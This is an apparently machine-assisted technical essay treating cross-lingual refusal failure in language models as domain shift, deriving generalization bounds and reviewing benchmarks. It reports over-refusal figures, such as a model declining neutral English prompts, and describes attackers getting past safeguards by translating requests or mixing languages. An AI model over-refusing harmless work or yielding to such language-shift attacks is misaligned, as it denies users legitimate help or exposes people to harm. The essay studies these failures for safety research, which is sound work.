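# Cross-lingual safety failure as domain shift: can generalization bounds predict where refusal breaks down?

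## What refusal is, and how a change of language becomes a change of domain

A language model refuses a request when it declines to answer, usually because a full answer could help someone do harm. Developers train nearly every chat model to refuse before releasing it, mostly using English material. A model that refuses a request in English will sometimes answer a faithful translation of it, most often in languages with little text in the training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open-weight models from 2024 in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the best-resourced languages and 43.9% in the least-resourced ones. The best-resourced languages each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, while the least-resourced, which include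 Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, each make up less than 0.1%.

The models often understood the translated requests well enough to answer them, so failure to understand the language cannot be the whole explanation. Something they had learned from training in English did not carry over to the other languages.

In machine learning, the theory of domain adaptation deals with failures like this. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with the example of a spam filter. A user trains the filter on a company mailbox, copies its settings to a home computer, and finds that it mistakes many personal messages for spam. The task is the same, but the mail is different and the new mail is unlabelled. The field's theorems relate a classifier's error on new data to its error on the old data and to some measure of the distance between the two datasets. If we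 treat English requests as the old data and Amharic requests as the new data, such theorems might let developers predict where refusal will break down.

### How models learn to refuse

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Developers usually add refusal by first fine-tuning the model on example answers, some of which are refusals, and then using feedback on the model's own answers to strengthen the behaviour they want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes traditional refusal as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model fully complies with a safe prompt and refuses an unsafe one.

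One common form of the second step trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the preferred answer was a refusal, and the rejected one was the answer that the partly trained model would otherwise have given. The developers tried refusals written by people and refusals that the model produced under a special instruction, and kept the second kind. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and over many pairs the model learns which categories of request call for refusal.

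A model has to infer the rule for refusal from examples. If nearly all the examples are in English, they fit "refuse requests of this kind" and "refuse English requests of this kind" equally well. Which rule the model ends up closer to depends on everything else it has learned.

The English bias has practical causes. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) lists several: native speakers willing to work on harmful material are expensive and slow to recruit, machine translation does not supply local context, and well-aligned models tend to refuse to translate harmful prompts. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) adds that most alignment methods need large annotated datasets, which most of the world's languages lack. Developers have been slow to fill this gap, or at least to report doing so. *The State of Multilingual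 LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranking models with published reports. Of these models, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only 5 of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training and red-teaming (tests in which people try to draw out harmful answers).

### Two kinds of error

The standard formal model comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A domain is a pair: a distribution D over inputs, and a function f that gives each input its correct label. Here the inputs are requests made in one language. Let f(x) = 1 if the model ought to refuse request x, and 0 if it ought to answer. Let h(x) = 1 if the model does refuse. The source language is the one in which developers mainly trained refusal, and the target language is the one under test. The two errors are then

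ε_S(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f_S(x)], with x drawn from D_S,

ε_T(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f_T(x)], with x drawn from D_T.

Ben-David and colleagues allow f to take values between 0 and 1, for inputs whose label is not fully determined. Refusal needs these intermediate values because it is not always clear whether a request should be refused. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in 13 language settings, took its safety rules from regional regulations and kept only items where at least four of five strong models agreed on the label. Human annotators still matched the final labels only 81.6% of the time.

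A wrong decision can be a missed refusal, where the model answers a request it should have declined, or an over-refusal, where it declines a harmless one. Write π for the share of requests that are harmful, m for the rate of missed refusals among them, and o for the rate of over-refusal among the rest. Then

ε = π·m + (1 − π)·o.

Since π is small in ordinary use, the first term contributes little. The invented figures below illustrate a possible consequence for 10,000 requests in each language, 3% of them harmful.

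| | English | Target language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 300 | 300 |
| Missed refusals | 30 (10%) | 180 (60%) |
| Harmless requests | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Over-refusals | 388 (4%) | 97 (1%) |
| All errors | 418 (4.2%) | 277 (2.8%) |

Missed refusals rose sixfold, yet overall error fell by a third. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same two models would have error rates of 7% and 30.5%.

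A real model has shown a drop in over-refusal like the one assumed here. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many of them mentioning race or ethnicity, but none of the Swahili versions. A model that has become less likely to refuse requests of any kind will score better on harmless requests and worse on harmful ones. For this reason, Aziz and colleagues score the two kinds separately. Neuwinger and colleagues go further by matching each harmful request with a benign one that uses the same sentence frame and differs only in the filled-in words.

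### Three kinds of shift

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distributional shift, sets out the usual categories of domain change by factoring the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y. Here p is the source distribution and q is the target distribution.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not, so p(x)p(y|x) becomes q(x)p(y|x). For example, a request for help with forging a prescription is as harmful in Amharic as in English, though the two are written in different scripts.

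In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so p(x|y)p(y) becomes p(x|y)q(y). Suppose one request in fifty is harmful in English and one in twenty in another language. A refusal threshold that strikes a good balance in English between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones will then be poorly set for the other language, even if harmful requests are just as easy to recognise there.

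Conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, changes the rule that maps inputs to labels, so p(x)p(y|x) becomes p(x)q(y|x). A satirical verse about a king is ordinary humour in one country and a crime in another. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) groups such cases under "legal landmines", including insults to the monarch, blasphemy laws and restrictions on photography. The meaning of a word can shift in the same way. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur against people of Asian descent who have adopted Western ways.

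The amount of conditional shift depends partly on whose rules apply. *SafeWorld* (2024) defines legal safety as abiding by the policies of each country's government, so f varies by country by definition. It would vary far less for a developer with one worldwide policy. Languages also do not correspond to jurisdictions, so Zhao and colleagues had to treat French in France and in Canada as separate settings.

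Conditional shift is also hard to define across languages, because it compares the two labelling rules at the same input, and raw English text and raw Amharic text share almost no inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of conditional shift is then ill-defined, because the source data are consistent with any source rule on inputs that never occur in the source. They propose matching each source input with nearby target inputs and comparing labels across the matched pairs. For languages, translation can provide the matching. If t(x) is the translation of x, conditional shift can be read as how often f_S(x) and f_T(t(x)) disagree.

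### Parallel prompts and real traffic

Most experiments on refusal across languages use parallel prompts, the same requests translated into each language tested. The dataset that Aziz and colleagues extended has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in every language. The share of harmful requests is therefore constant, which rules out label shift. Each request also keeps its correct label when translated, so conditional shift nearly disappears. If refusal still falls, the cause must be either translation errors or covariate shift, meaning how the model handles the new words and script.

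Translation doesn't always preserve the correct label. It can soften or garble a request, and a few requests change legal status when translated. The original labels are also imperfect. When safety experts fluent in the languages reviewed the prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues, they endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because a prompt labeled benign still read as harmful. Measuring over-refusal on such prompts will overstate it.

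People who use chatbots in different languages send different kinds of messages. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and found that search-like questions predominate among speakers of Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, while casual dialogue is notably more common in English than in other languages. The share of toxic messages also varies, at least between platforms. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that 2.9% of user messages in its own collection are toxic, compared with 3.08% and 6.05% in two earlier ones. Toxicity is only a rough proxy for requests that a model should refuse, but a twofold difference between collections is enough to change the balance of errors in the formula above.

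Local harms are the harder problem. Choi and colleagues describe frauds built around *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that Korean tenants pay. No translation of an English test set would contain these frauds. Some research teams now build tests with both translated and localised prompts. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrite each one as people in those communities would naturally put it. Localised prompts are not always more dangerous. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments on one benchmark, seven of eight leading open models gave harmful answers less often, on average, to localised prompts than to plain translations. A result on parallel prompts can therefore overstate or understate how often a model gives harmful answers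 in real traffic.

Theory helps least with concept shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any inductive model, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. For example, a model trained only on English examples cannot infer Thai law from them.

### Predicting a loss and bounding it

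Someone who has measured refusal rates in twenty languages can plot each rate against the language's share of web text, fit a line and predict the rate for a twenty-first. If the correlation is strong, the prediction will usually be close, which may be enough for a developer with a limited testing budget. But the fitted line doesn't bound the error for the next language or the next model. Even the assumption that English is the safest language can be wrong. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often to the original English prompts than to their translations.

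A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far the true error can be from the error on a sample. In the basic form given by Redko and colleagues, the two differ by no more than a stated amount, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of the sample. This form assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Bounds for a new domain typically add a divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, and often a term for how well any single rule could do on both.

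Ben-David and colleagues assume very little about how the two domains are related, which limits what their bound can guarantee. The bound is relative to the error of the best single rule for both domains together, and that error could itself be large. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), by the same lead author with Luu and others, examines which assumptions about the two distributions successful adaptation requires. The bounds are also hard to apply in practice, because most of those that Redko and colleagues catalogue contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

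A bound on overall error is also a weak limit on missed refusals when harmful requests are rare. By the formula for ε, a bound on ε alone guarantees only that the missed-refusal rate m is at most ε/π. If 3% of requests are harmful, a model can keep total error below 3% while answering almost every harmful request. The bound is then vacuous for missed refusals, meaning true but uninformative. On a test set that is half harmful, a 10% bound on total error caps missed refusals at 20%. A bound meant to protect people should therefore cover harmful requests on their own, or at least a balanced set.

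### Where the classifier analogy strains

A language model generates text, usually with some randomness, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Researchers often remove the randomness by always taking the most likely next word, and then use a second model to judge whether the reply is a refusal. The function they call h, which maps each request to yes or no, is therefore the model, the decoding method and the judge together. When Aziz and colleagues checked 600 replies, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators 92.5% of the time, and its errors leaned towards labelling replies as refusals when they were not.

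Some replies fit neither category. Choi and colleagues count irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from refusals. Among the 27 models they label "local" (the other 10 are frontier models), the rate of such answers had a correlation of −0.81 with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Several models with low attack success had failed to engage with the request. This matters most in languages that a model handles badly, where two common measures give different results. A garbled reply counts as a missed refusal if one measures only whether the model refused, but as a safety success if one measures whether the answer did harm.

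Training has also moved away from the binary decision. Yuan and colleagues showed that OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse based on the prompt's apparent intent, answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more suspicious request for the same facts. For GPT-5, they instead graded the output, with a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a partial, high-level answer could score well. A yes/no function h can still describe such a model if we redefine the label as "this answer is unsafe", but the error then depends on both what the user asked and what the model wrote.

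The usual domain adaptation setting, in which a learner has labelled source data and few or no target labels, also leaves out pretraining. Before refusal training begins, a language model has normally been trained on text in the target language, sometimes a lot of it. Even nominally English corpora contain other languages, and Yong and colleagues argue that developers therefore cannot exempt a language from safety tests merely because they never fine-tuned on it. This earlier exposure may help refusal transfer, since the model can encode translations of a sentence similarly. The theory can partly account for this because, as Chen and Xia note, the inputs x may be raw text or a learned representation of it. The choice matters a great deal, since two languages with no strings in common may still have similar representations.

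Ben-David and colleagues assume that each domain's samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and their errors are averages over it. Of their assumptions, this one fits worst, because an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail and can choose the language as well as the wording. The adversarial prompts of Choi and colleagues came from an automated process that revised each request until some model complied, so they don't represent any population of users. One could treat them as a domain of their own, but that domain would change every time a developer patched the model. Attackers can also mix languages within a sentence, as bilingual speakers routinely do. Yong and colleagues cite several studies in which such mixtures got past safeguards, and these requests belong to neither the source domain nor the target.

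## Upper bounds on error in a new language and the divergences they use

Ben-David and colleagues proved the bound that most later work builds on. It says that a classifier's error in the target domain is at most the sum of three quantities: its error in the source domain, a distance between the inputs of the two domains, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach on both. Applied to refusal, it would limit a model's error on Swahili requests using its error on English ones. Of the three quantities, only the lowest combined error would require labelled Swahili requests to estimate. The bound's usefulness depends largely on how one measures the distance.

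### Deriving the bound

The most obvious distance is the L1 divergence. To compute it, one looks for the set of inputs whose probability differs most between the two domains, and doubles the difference:

d₁(S, T) = 2 · max |Pr_S(B) − Pr_T(B)|, over all sets of inputs B.

For English and Amharic, B could be the set of all requests written in the Ethiopic script. It contains almost no English requests and nearly every Amharic one, so d₁ is close to 2, its maximum. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound that uses d₁ but point out two faults in it. Nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. d₁ also takes into account every possible set of inputs, including sets unrelated to the errors of the classifiers under study.

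They therefore restrict the sets. Let H be the hypothesis class, meaning the set of classifiers among which the learner chooses. Any two classifiers h and h′ in H disagree on some set of requests. If h refuses requests about weapons and drugs, and h′ refuses requests about drugs and fraud, they disagree about weapons and fraud. HΔH is the collection of all such disagreement sets, one for each pair of classifiers in H. Write ε_S(h, h′) for the share of source requests on which h and h′ disagree, and ε_T(h, h′) for the share of target requests. The HΔH-divergence is then

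d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

The divergence d is 0 when every pair of classifiers disagrees equally often in both languages. It reaches 2 when some pair agrees on every English request and disagrees on every Swahili one, or the reverse. Some papers leave out the factor of 2, so their d runs from 0 to 1 and their bounds contain d where this one contains ½d.

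We can count disagreements without knowing the correct answers. The correct answers enter only through the ideal joint error, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the classifier in H with the lowest sum of source and target error.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose h is wrong about a Swahili request. Then either h* is wrong about it too, or h and h* disagree, which gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

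Both h and h* belong to H, so the set on which they disagree is one of the sets in HΔH. Its probability can therefore differ between the two languages by at most ½d_HΔH:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½d_HΔH(S, T).

Finally, h and h* can disagree about an English request only if at least one of them is wrong about it:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound:

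**ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.**

If a model has 5% error in English, the divergence is 0.2, and the ideal classifier errs on 2% of requests in each language, then the model's error in Swahili is at most 5% + 10% + 4% = 19%. Its actual error may be far lower, because the divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers in H, while the proof uses only the disagreement between h and h*.

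The ideal joint error, λ, accounts for conditional shift. If the correct answer changes with the language and the classifiers in H cannot tell the two cases apart, each classifier must make mistakes in at least one language, and λ grows. Ben-David and colleagues comment that when λ is large, one cannot expect to find a good target classifier by training only on the source. λ is unknown without labelled target data, so people who use the bound generally have to assume it is small.

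### Estimating the divergence by telling the languages apart

The divergence itself needs only unlabelled text. One collects equal numbers of English and Swahili requests, labels each with its language, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. If its error rate is err, the estimate is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2 · err).

Researchers call this number the proxy A-distance, where A stands for the collection of sets the divergence uses. A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2.

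In the earlier paper *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tried the method on part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They trained a tagger on 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, tested it on biomedical abstracts, and estimated the distance between the two domains from 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain. They compared the original three million word features with two versions compressed to 200 dimensions, one by random projection and the other by structural correspondence learning, which describes each feature by how often it occurs alongside features common to both domains.

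| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Error of domain classifier that this implies | Training loss | Tagging error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 5% | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 44% | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 45% | 0.07 | 21.6% |

The random projection brought the domains close together but destroyed much of the information that a tagger needs, and its error was the highest of the three. With the original features, a classifier could tell newspaper text from biomedical text about 95% of the time, yet the tagger still tagged three words in four correctly. A bound that adds half the divergence of 1.796, or about 0.9, would have allowed an error of at least 90%. The comparison is loose, because the theorem covers yes/no labels and the tagger chose among many tags, but it shows that the distance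 alone is a poor guide to the error.

Ben-David and colleagues warn that putting the proxy into the bound does not yield a valid upper bound on target error. Finding the best linear separator is computationally intractable in general, even approximately, so researchers minimise a convenient substitute for the error instead. The resulting classifier can do no better than the best one, so the proxy tends to underestimate d.

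A single classifier from H also measures a smaller quantity than the bound requires. It detects differences between domains in how often one classifier outputs a positive label, whereas the HΔH divergence measures differences in how often two classifiers disagree. The theorem in the earlier paper used the smaller quantity, but its proof applies it to the set of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, which may not be the set that any one classifier in H labels positive. The 2010 version corrects this by taking the maximum over HΔH.

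The last problem is sample size. With m unlabelled requests per language, the 2010 theorem adds a correction of

4 · √[(2V · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and V is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can split in every possible way. For linear classifiers on vectors of n numbers, as Redko and colleagues explain, it is n + 1. Many models with about eight billion parameters represent each word fragment internally as 4,096 numbers, so V = 4,097. With 10,000 requests per language and δ = 5%, the correction comes to about 11.4, or 1,140 percentage points. Bringing it down to 10 points would take roughly 260 million requests in each language.

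In 4,096 dimensions, a linear domain classifier trained on a typical test set of 2,000 prompts can almost always separate them perfectly, even if their labels are random. Perfect separation of the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the activations (the numbers inside the model) contain information about the language. The classifier has to be tested on prompts it was not trained on.

The estimated divergence also depends on H. Redko and colleagues show two samples that a curved decision boundary can separate but a linear classifier cannot, so the divergence between them changes greatly with the choice of H. A richer H tends to raise d and the sampling correction, but it can lower λ, because a larger class is more likely to contain a classifier that does well in both languages.

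At one extreme, H contains only two classifiers, "always refuse" and "never refuse". Any pair drawn from H either disagrees on every prompt or agrees on every prompt, whatever the language, so d = 0 for any two languages. But if half the test prompts in each language are harmful, each classifier is wrong half the time in each language. The two error rates add up to λ = 100%, so the bound is at least 100% and rules out no error rate. At the other extreme, H contains every possible classifier, and the divergence becomes the L1 divergence again.

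### Other measures of distance

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) replaced the yes/no comparison with an arbitrary loss, a number for how bad it is to give one answer when another is correct. Its discrepancy distance is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the pair's average loss against each other in one domain and in the other. The distance suits a system that scores each request's harm from 0 to 10. For yes/no errors, it equals ½d_HΔH and is just as hard to compute.

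Their bound combines the remaining terms differently. Let h_S and h_T be the best classifiers in H for the source and the target. The target error of h is then at most the sum of

- the target error of h_T,
- the disagreement between h and h_S on source inputs,
- the discrepancy distance,
- the disagreement between h_S and h_T on source inputs.

Suppose that the classifier in use is the best one in both languages and errs on 5% of requests in each. The disagreement terms are then zero, and the bound is 5% plus the discrepancy. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues counts the same 5% three times, once as source error and twice in λ, for a total of 15% plus the same discrepancy. Both bounds are still large when the discrepancy is large.

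Mansour and colleagues also use the distance to adapt a classifier. They reweight the source examples so that the sample resembles the target as closely as possible. Reweighting cannot add inputs that the source lacks, so if no English request resembles a Swahili one in the chosen representation, no weighting will make the two samples similar.

Other bounds come from information theory. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gap between training and target error using the classifier's dependence on individual training examples and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between source and target. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an input's probabilities under the two distributions. It becomes infinite when the source regularly produces inputs that never occur in the target, which is nearly the case for English and Amharic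 text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is then vacuous and derive versions with other divergences, including the Wasserstein distance.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps every input to a set of features using a function called a kernel, then takes the distance between the average features of the two domains. With the simplest kernel, the MMD between English and Swahili is the distance between their average activations.

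An artificial case shows how these differ from d_HΔH. Suppose a single number represents each request, 0 for every English request and 0.01 for every Swahili request. A threshold at 0.005 separates the languages perfectly, so d₁ and the HΔH-divergence for threshold classifiers are both 2, and the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance and the simplest MMD are both 0.01. If the Swahili value changes to 100, the first three measures stay the same, while the Wasserstein distance and the MMD rise to 100.

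Measures that depend on how far apart the inputs are look better suited to languages that a model encodes similarly but not identically. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the corresponding bounds together. In the Wasserstein bound, target error is at most source error plus the Wasserstein distance, the ideal joint error and a sampling term. In the MMD bound, it is at most source error plus twice the MMD plus a constant that depends on the complexity of H and on how well the kernel approximates the H-divergence.

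Both bounds assume that the loss changes gradually between inputs, since otherwise a small distance between two inputs doesn't guarantee a small difference in loss. A refusal decision, however, changes abruptly at its threshold. In the artificial case, a classifier that refuses everything below 0.005 refuses every English request and answers every Swahili one, although the distance is only 0.01. Wang and colleagues state the MMD bound on the condition that the kernel is rich enough, but they argue for it only informally, and the constant has to account for whatever the kernel misses. To learn much about refusal from either bound, one would need a graded refusal score and a limit on how steeply it can change.

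| Measure | What it compares | What its bound assumes | Estimating it from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 divergence | The probability of every possible set of inputs | Nothing about the classifiers | Impossible for arbitrary distributions |
| HΔH-divergence | How often pairs of classifiers in H disagree | Yes/no labels; useful only if λ is small | Train a domain classifier; the exact optimum is intractable for linear classifiers |
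| Discrepancy distance | The average loss between pairs of classifiers in H | A symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality | As hard as HΔH for yes/no errors; the sampling correction can reflect the actual data |
| KL divergence | The ratio of the two probabilities of each input | No source inputs that are impossible in the target | Requires estimates of probability ratios, which are unreliable in high dimensions |
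| MMD | Average features under a chosen kernel | A kernel rich enough to capture the classifiers' behaviour | Cheap: average over pairs of inputs, with no training |
| Wasserstein distance | The work needed to turn one distribution into the other | A loss that changes gradually with the input | Solve a matching problem; high dimensions can require very large samples |

Changing the divergence measure does not remove the need for labelled target data, because the Wasserstein bound keeps λ and the constant in the MMD bound includes the best error achievable on the two domains.

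### Replacing the ideal joint error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, object that λ is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. They replace it with the gap between the two correct labelling rules, f_S and f_T. With d on the scale from 0 to 2, their Theorem 4.1 is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}.

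For yes/no labels, E_S|f_S − f_T| is the share of source inputs that the two rules label differently, and E_T|f_S − f_T| is the corresponding share of target inputs. The divergence covers the sets on which two classifiers' scores differ by more than some threshold. When the classifiers output only yes or no, these are the disagreement sets of HΔH.

The proof resembles the earlier one, with the labelling rules in place of h*. Moving from target to source first gives

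ε_T(h, f_T) ≤ ε_S(h, f_T) + ½d ≤ ε_S(h, f_S) + ε_S(f_S, f_T) + ½d.

Changing the labelling rule first and the domain second gives the same result with ε_T(f_S, f_T) in place of ε_S(f_S, f_T). The theorem uses the smaller of these two terms.

The new term measures conditional shift directly and, unlike λ, does not depend on H. Estimating it requires target labels, but it should be close to zero on parallel prompts.

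The proof works only if the labelling rule it uses belongs to H, a condition that the theorem omits. The divergence covers only disagreements between members of H, but the proof applies it to the disagreement between h and a labelling rule. If the rule is not in H, the inequality can fail. Suppose that H contains only "always refuse" and "never refuse", and that 2% of English requests and 5% of Swahili requests are harmful under a shared labelling rule. The divergence and the gap between the labelling rules are then both 0. The classifier that never refuses has an error of 2% in English and 5% in Swahili, but the formula would cap its Swahili error at 2%. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds in this case, because λ is 7% and the cap is 9%.

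For refusal, the condition requires that some classifier in H decide every request correctly. This is a strong assumption when H contains only linear classifiers on a model's activations. Enlarging H to include the true rule may raise the divergence and cannot lower it.

The gap between the rules also has the problem that Chen and Xia identified. When the two languages occupy separate regions of the representation, the gap is ill-defined and can be set to zero. The divergence must then account for everything that could go wrong in the new language.

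### Why a recognisable language makes the bound vacuous

Suppose a linear classifier h, applied to a model's activations, determines whether the model refuses a request. Each request produces an activation vector z, and the model refuses when a weighted sum of z's entries, w·z, exceeds a threshold b. The vectors that lead to refusal form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

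H also contains the classifier h₀ that never refuses, whose weights and threshold are all zero. Any h disagrees with h₀ on exactly the inputs that h refuses. Every half-space is therefore a disagreement set and belongs to HΔH.

Now suppose that some flat boundary separates Swahili activations from English ones. One classifier in H, call it h_L, answers 1 for every Swahili request and 0 for every English one. It is a language detector and has nothing to do with harm. But it belongs to H, so the divergence has to take account of it. It disagrees with h₀ on every Swahili request and on no English request, which gives

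d_HΔH = 2 · |0 − 1| = 2.

The bound becomes ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 100% + λ. The divergence doesn't depend on the model's own behaviour, so the bound is at least 100% whether the model makes the right decision on every Swahili request or the wrong one on every request.

When missed refusals are the main concern, the bound should be computed on harmful requests only. This removes the λ term, because a classifier that always refuses never misses a harmful request in either language, so λ = 0. The missed-refusal rate in Swahili is then at most the rate in English plus ½d, where d compares harmful requests in the two languages. If a linear classifier can tell the Swahili requests from the English ones, ½d is again 100%, and the bound rules out no missed-refusal rate.

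Even an imperfect language detector can make the bound too loose to be useful. If the detector errs on a share e of requests, with the languages equally common, then ½d is at least 1 − 2e. Suppose that source error and λ together come to 5%, and a developer wants to guarantee at most 20% error in Swahili. The best linear language detector would have to be wrong at least 42.5% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. A detector with 5% error raises the bound to at least 95%.

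Languages are usually easy to tell apart in raw text, often by script alone, but inside a model this could vary from layer to layer. A chat model that replies to Swahili in Swahili must encode the language somewhere in its activations, but a linear classifier may not be able to detect it at the point where refusal is determined. Training could be used to remove the language information there, but Zhao and colleagues show that matching the two languages' activation distributions can itself make low error in both languages impossible.

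Labelled examples in the target language offer another way out. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that gives weight α to its error on target examples and 1 − α to its error on source examples. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most

(1 − α) · (½d_HΔH + λ),

so the distance between languages matters less as α grows. They also derive the α that minimises their bound. As Redko and colleagues present the result, the source data should receive no weight at all once the number of labelled target examples reaches about V/A², where A is the sum of ½d, λ and a sampling term. With perfectly separable languages A is at least 1, so for linear classifiers on 4,096-dimensional activations the figure is at most about 4,100 examples. Beyond that point the theory would have a developer throw away the English refusal data. This advice comes from a worst-case estimate of how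 misleading English could be, and does not show that English examples actually hurt.

### Safety training that worked on separable prompts

A vacuous bound doesn't rule out any level of error, so a model may still perform well. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), safety training still worked when test prompts were almost perfectly separable from training prompts. The training sets and benchmarks are standard English collections, so the shift was in topic and wording, not in language.

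The experiments trained versions of three open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Other developers had already removed the built-in refusals from these versions. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on such pairs, which takes them in random order. The proposed method introduces the pairs from easy to hard in three stages. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer before this training is already closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one.

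To measure the shift, Kumar and colleagues converted each prompt to a vector with a separate sentence encoder and trained a linear classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random test prompt above a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. As a control, they split the training set in half and tried to tell the halves apart, which gave an AUC of 0.503.

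| Test set | AUC against training prompts | Harmful answers, untrained models | After standard DPO | After staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 73–94% | 2–46% | 0.3–10% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 74–90% | 18–35% | 7–21% |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 74–93% | 11–33% | 1–13% |

The ranges cover the three models. The average rate of harmful answers across models and test sets fell from about 85% before training to 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with the staged method.

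An AUC also sets a minimum for the divergence, because the geometry of the ROC curve requires ½d to be at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)). This minimum is about 0.73 for HEx-PHI and 0.94 for AdvBench. For linear classifiers on these vectors, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would therefore have been at least 73% and 94%. After staged training, the actual rates were at most 13.4% and 9.7%. The order was also wrong, since AdvBench was the easiest set to separate from the training data but drew the fewest harmful answers from all three models after staged training.

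Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 45.9% of the time after standard DPO and 9.7% of the time after staged training, on the same test set with the same AUC. A distance between two sets of prompts cannot explain this difference, because it does not depend on what the model learned.

The result does not carry over directly to languages. The sentence encoder's vectors are not the activations that produce refusals in these models, and the two could differ in how separable they are. The models also understood the test prompts about as well as the training prompts, which may not be true in Twi or Amharic. Earlier safety training may have left traces in the stripped models that made refusal easier to relearn.

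Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of prompts in these categories, compared with 16.5% in the better-covered ones. Staged training cut these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. The models failed more often in the less-covered categories under both methods, but the gap was 13.2 percentage points after standard DPO and only 3.1 after staged training.

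## What language-invariant representations cannot guarantee

The upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives little information about refusal when a simple classifier can recognise the language. One remedy is to change the representation until no classifier can. If English and Swahili requests have the same distribution inside the model, the divergence is zero, and if refusal also works in English, the first two terms of the bound are both small. This gives some hope that the refusal rule carries over to Swahili. The idea dates from the start of the theory, when Ben-David and colleagues suggested in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* that a good representation is crucial to adaptation.

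The usual method, domain-adversarial training, uses three networks. An encoder g turns each request x into a vector z = g(x). A classifier h decides from z whether to refuse, and learns from labelled English requests. A discriminator learns to tell from z which language the request was in, while the encoder learns to make the discriminator fail. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the general objective as

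minimise (source error of h on z) + α · (distance between source and target distributions of z),

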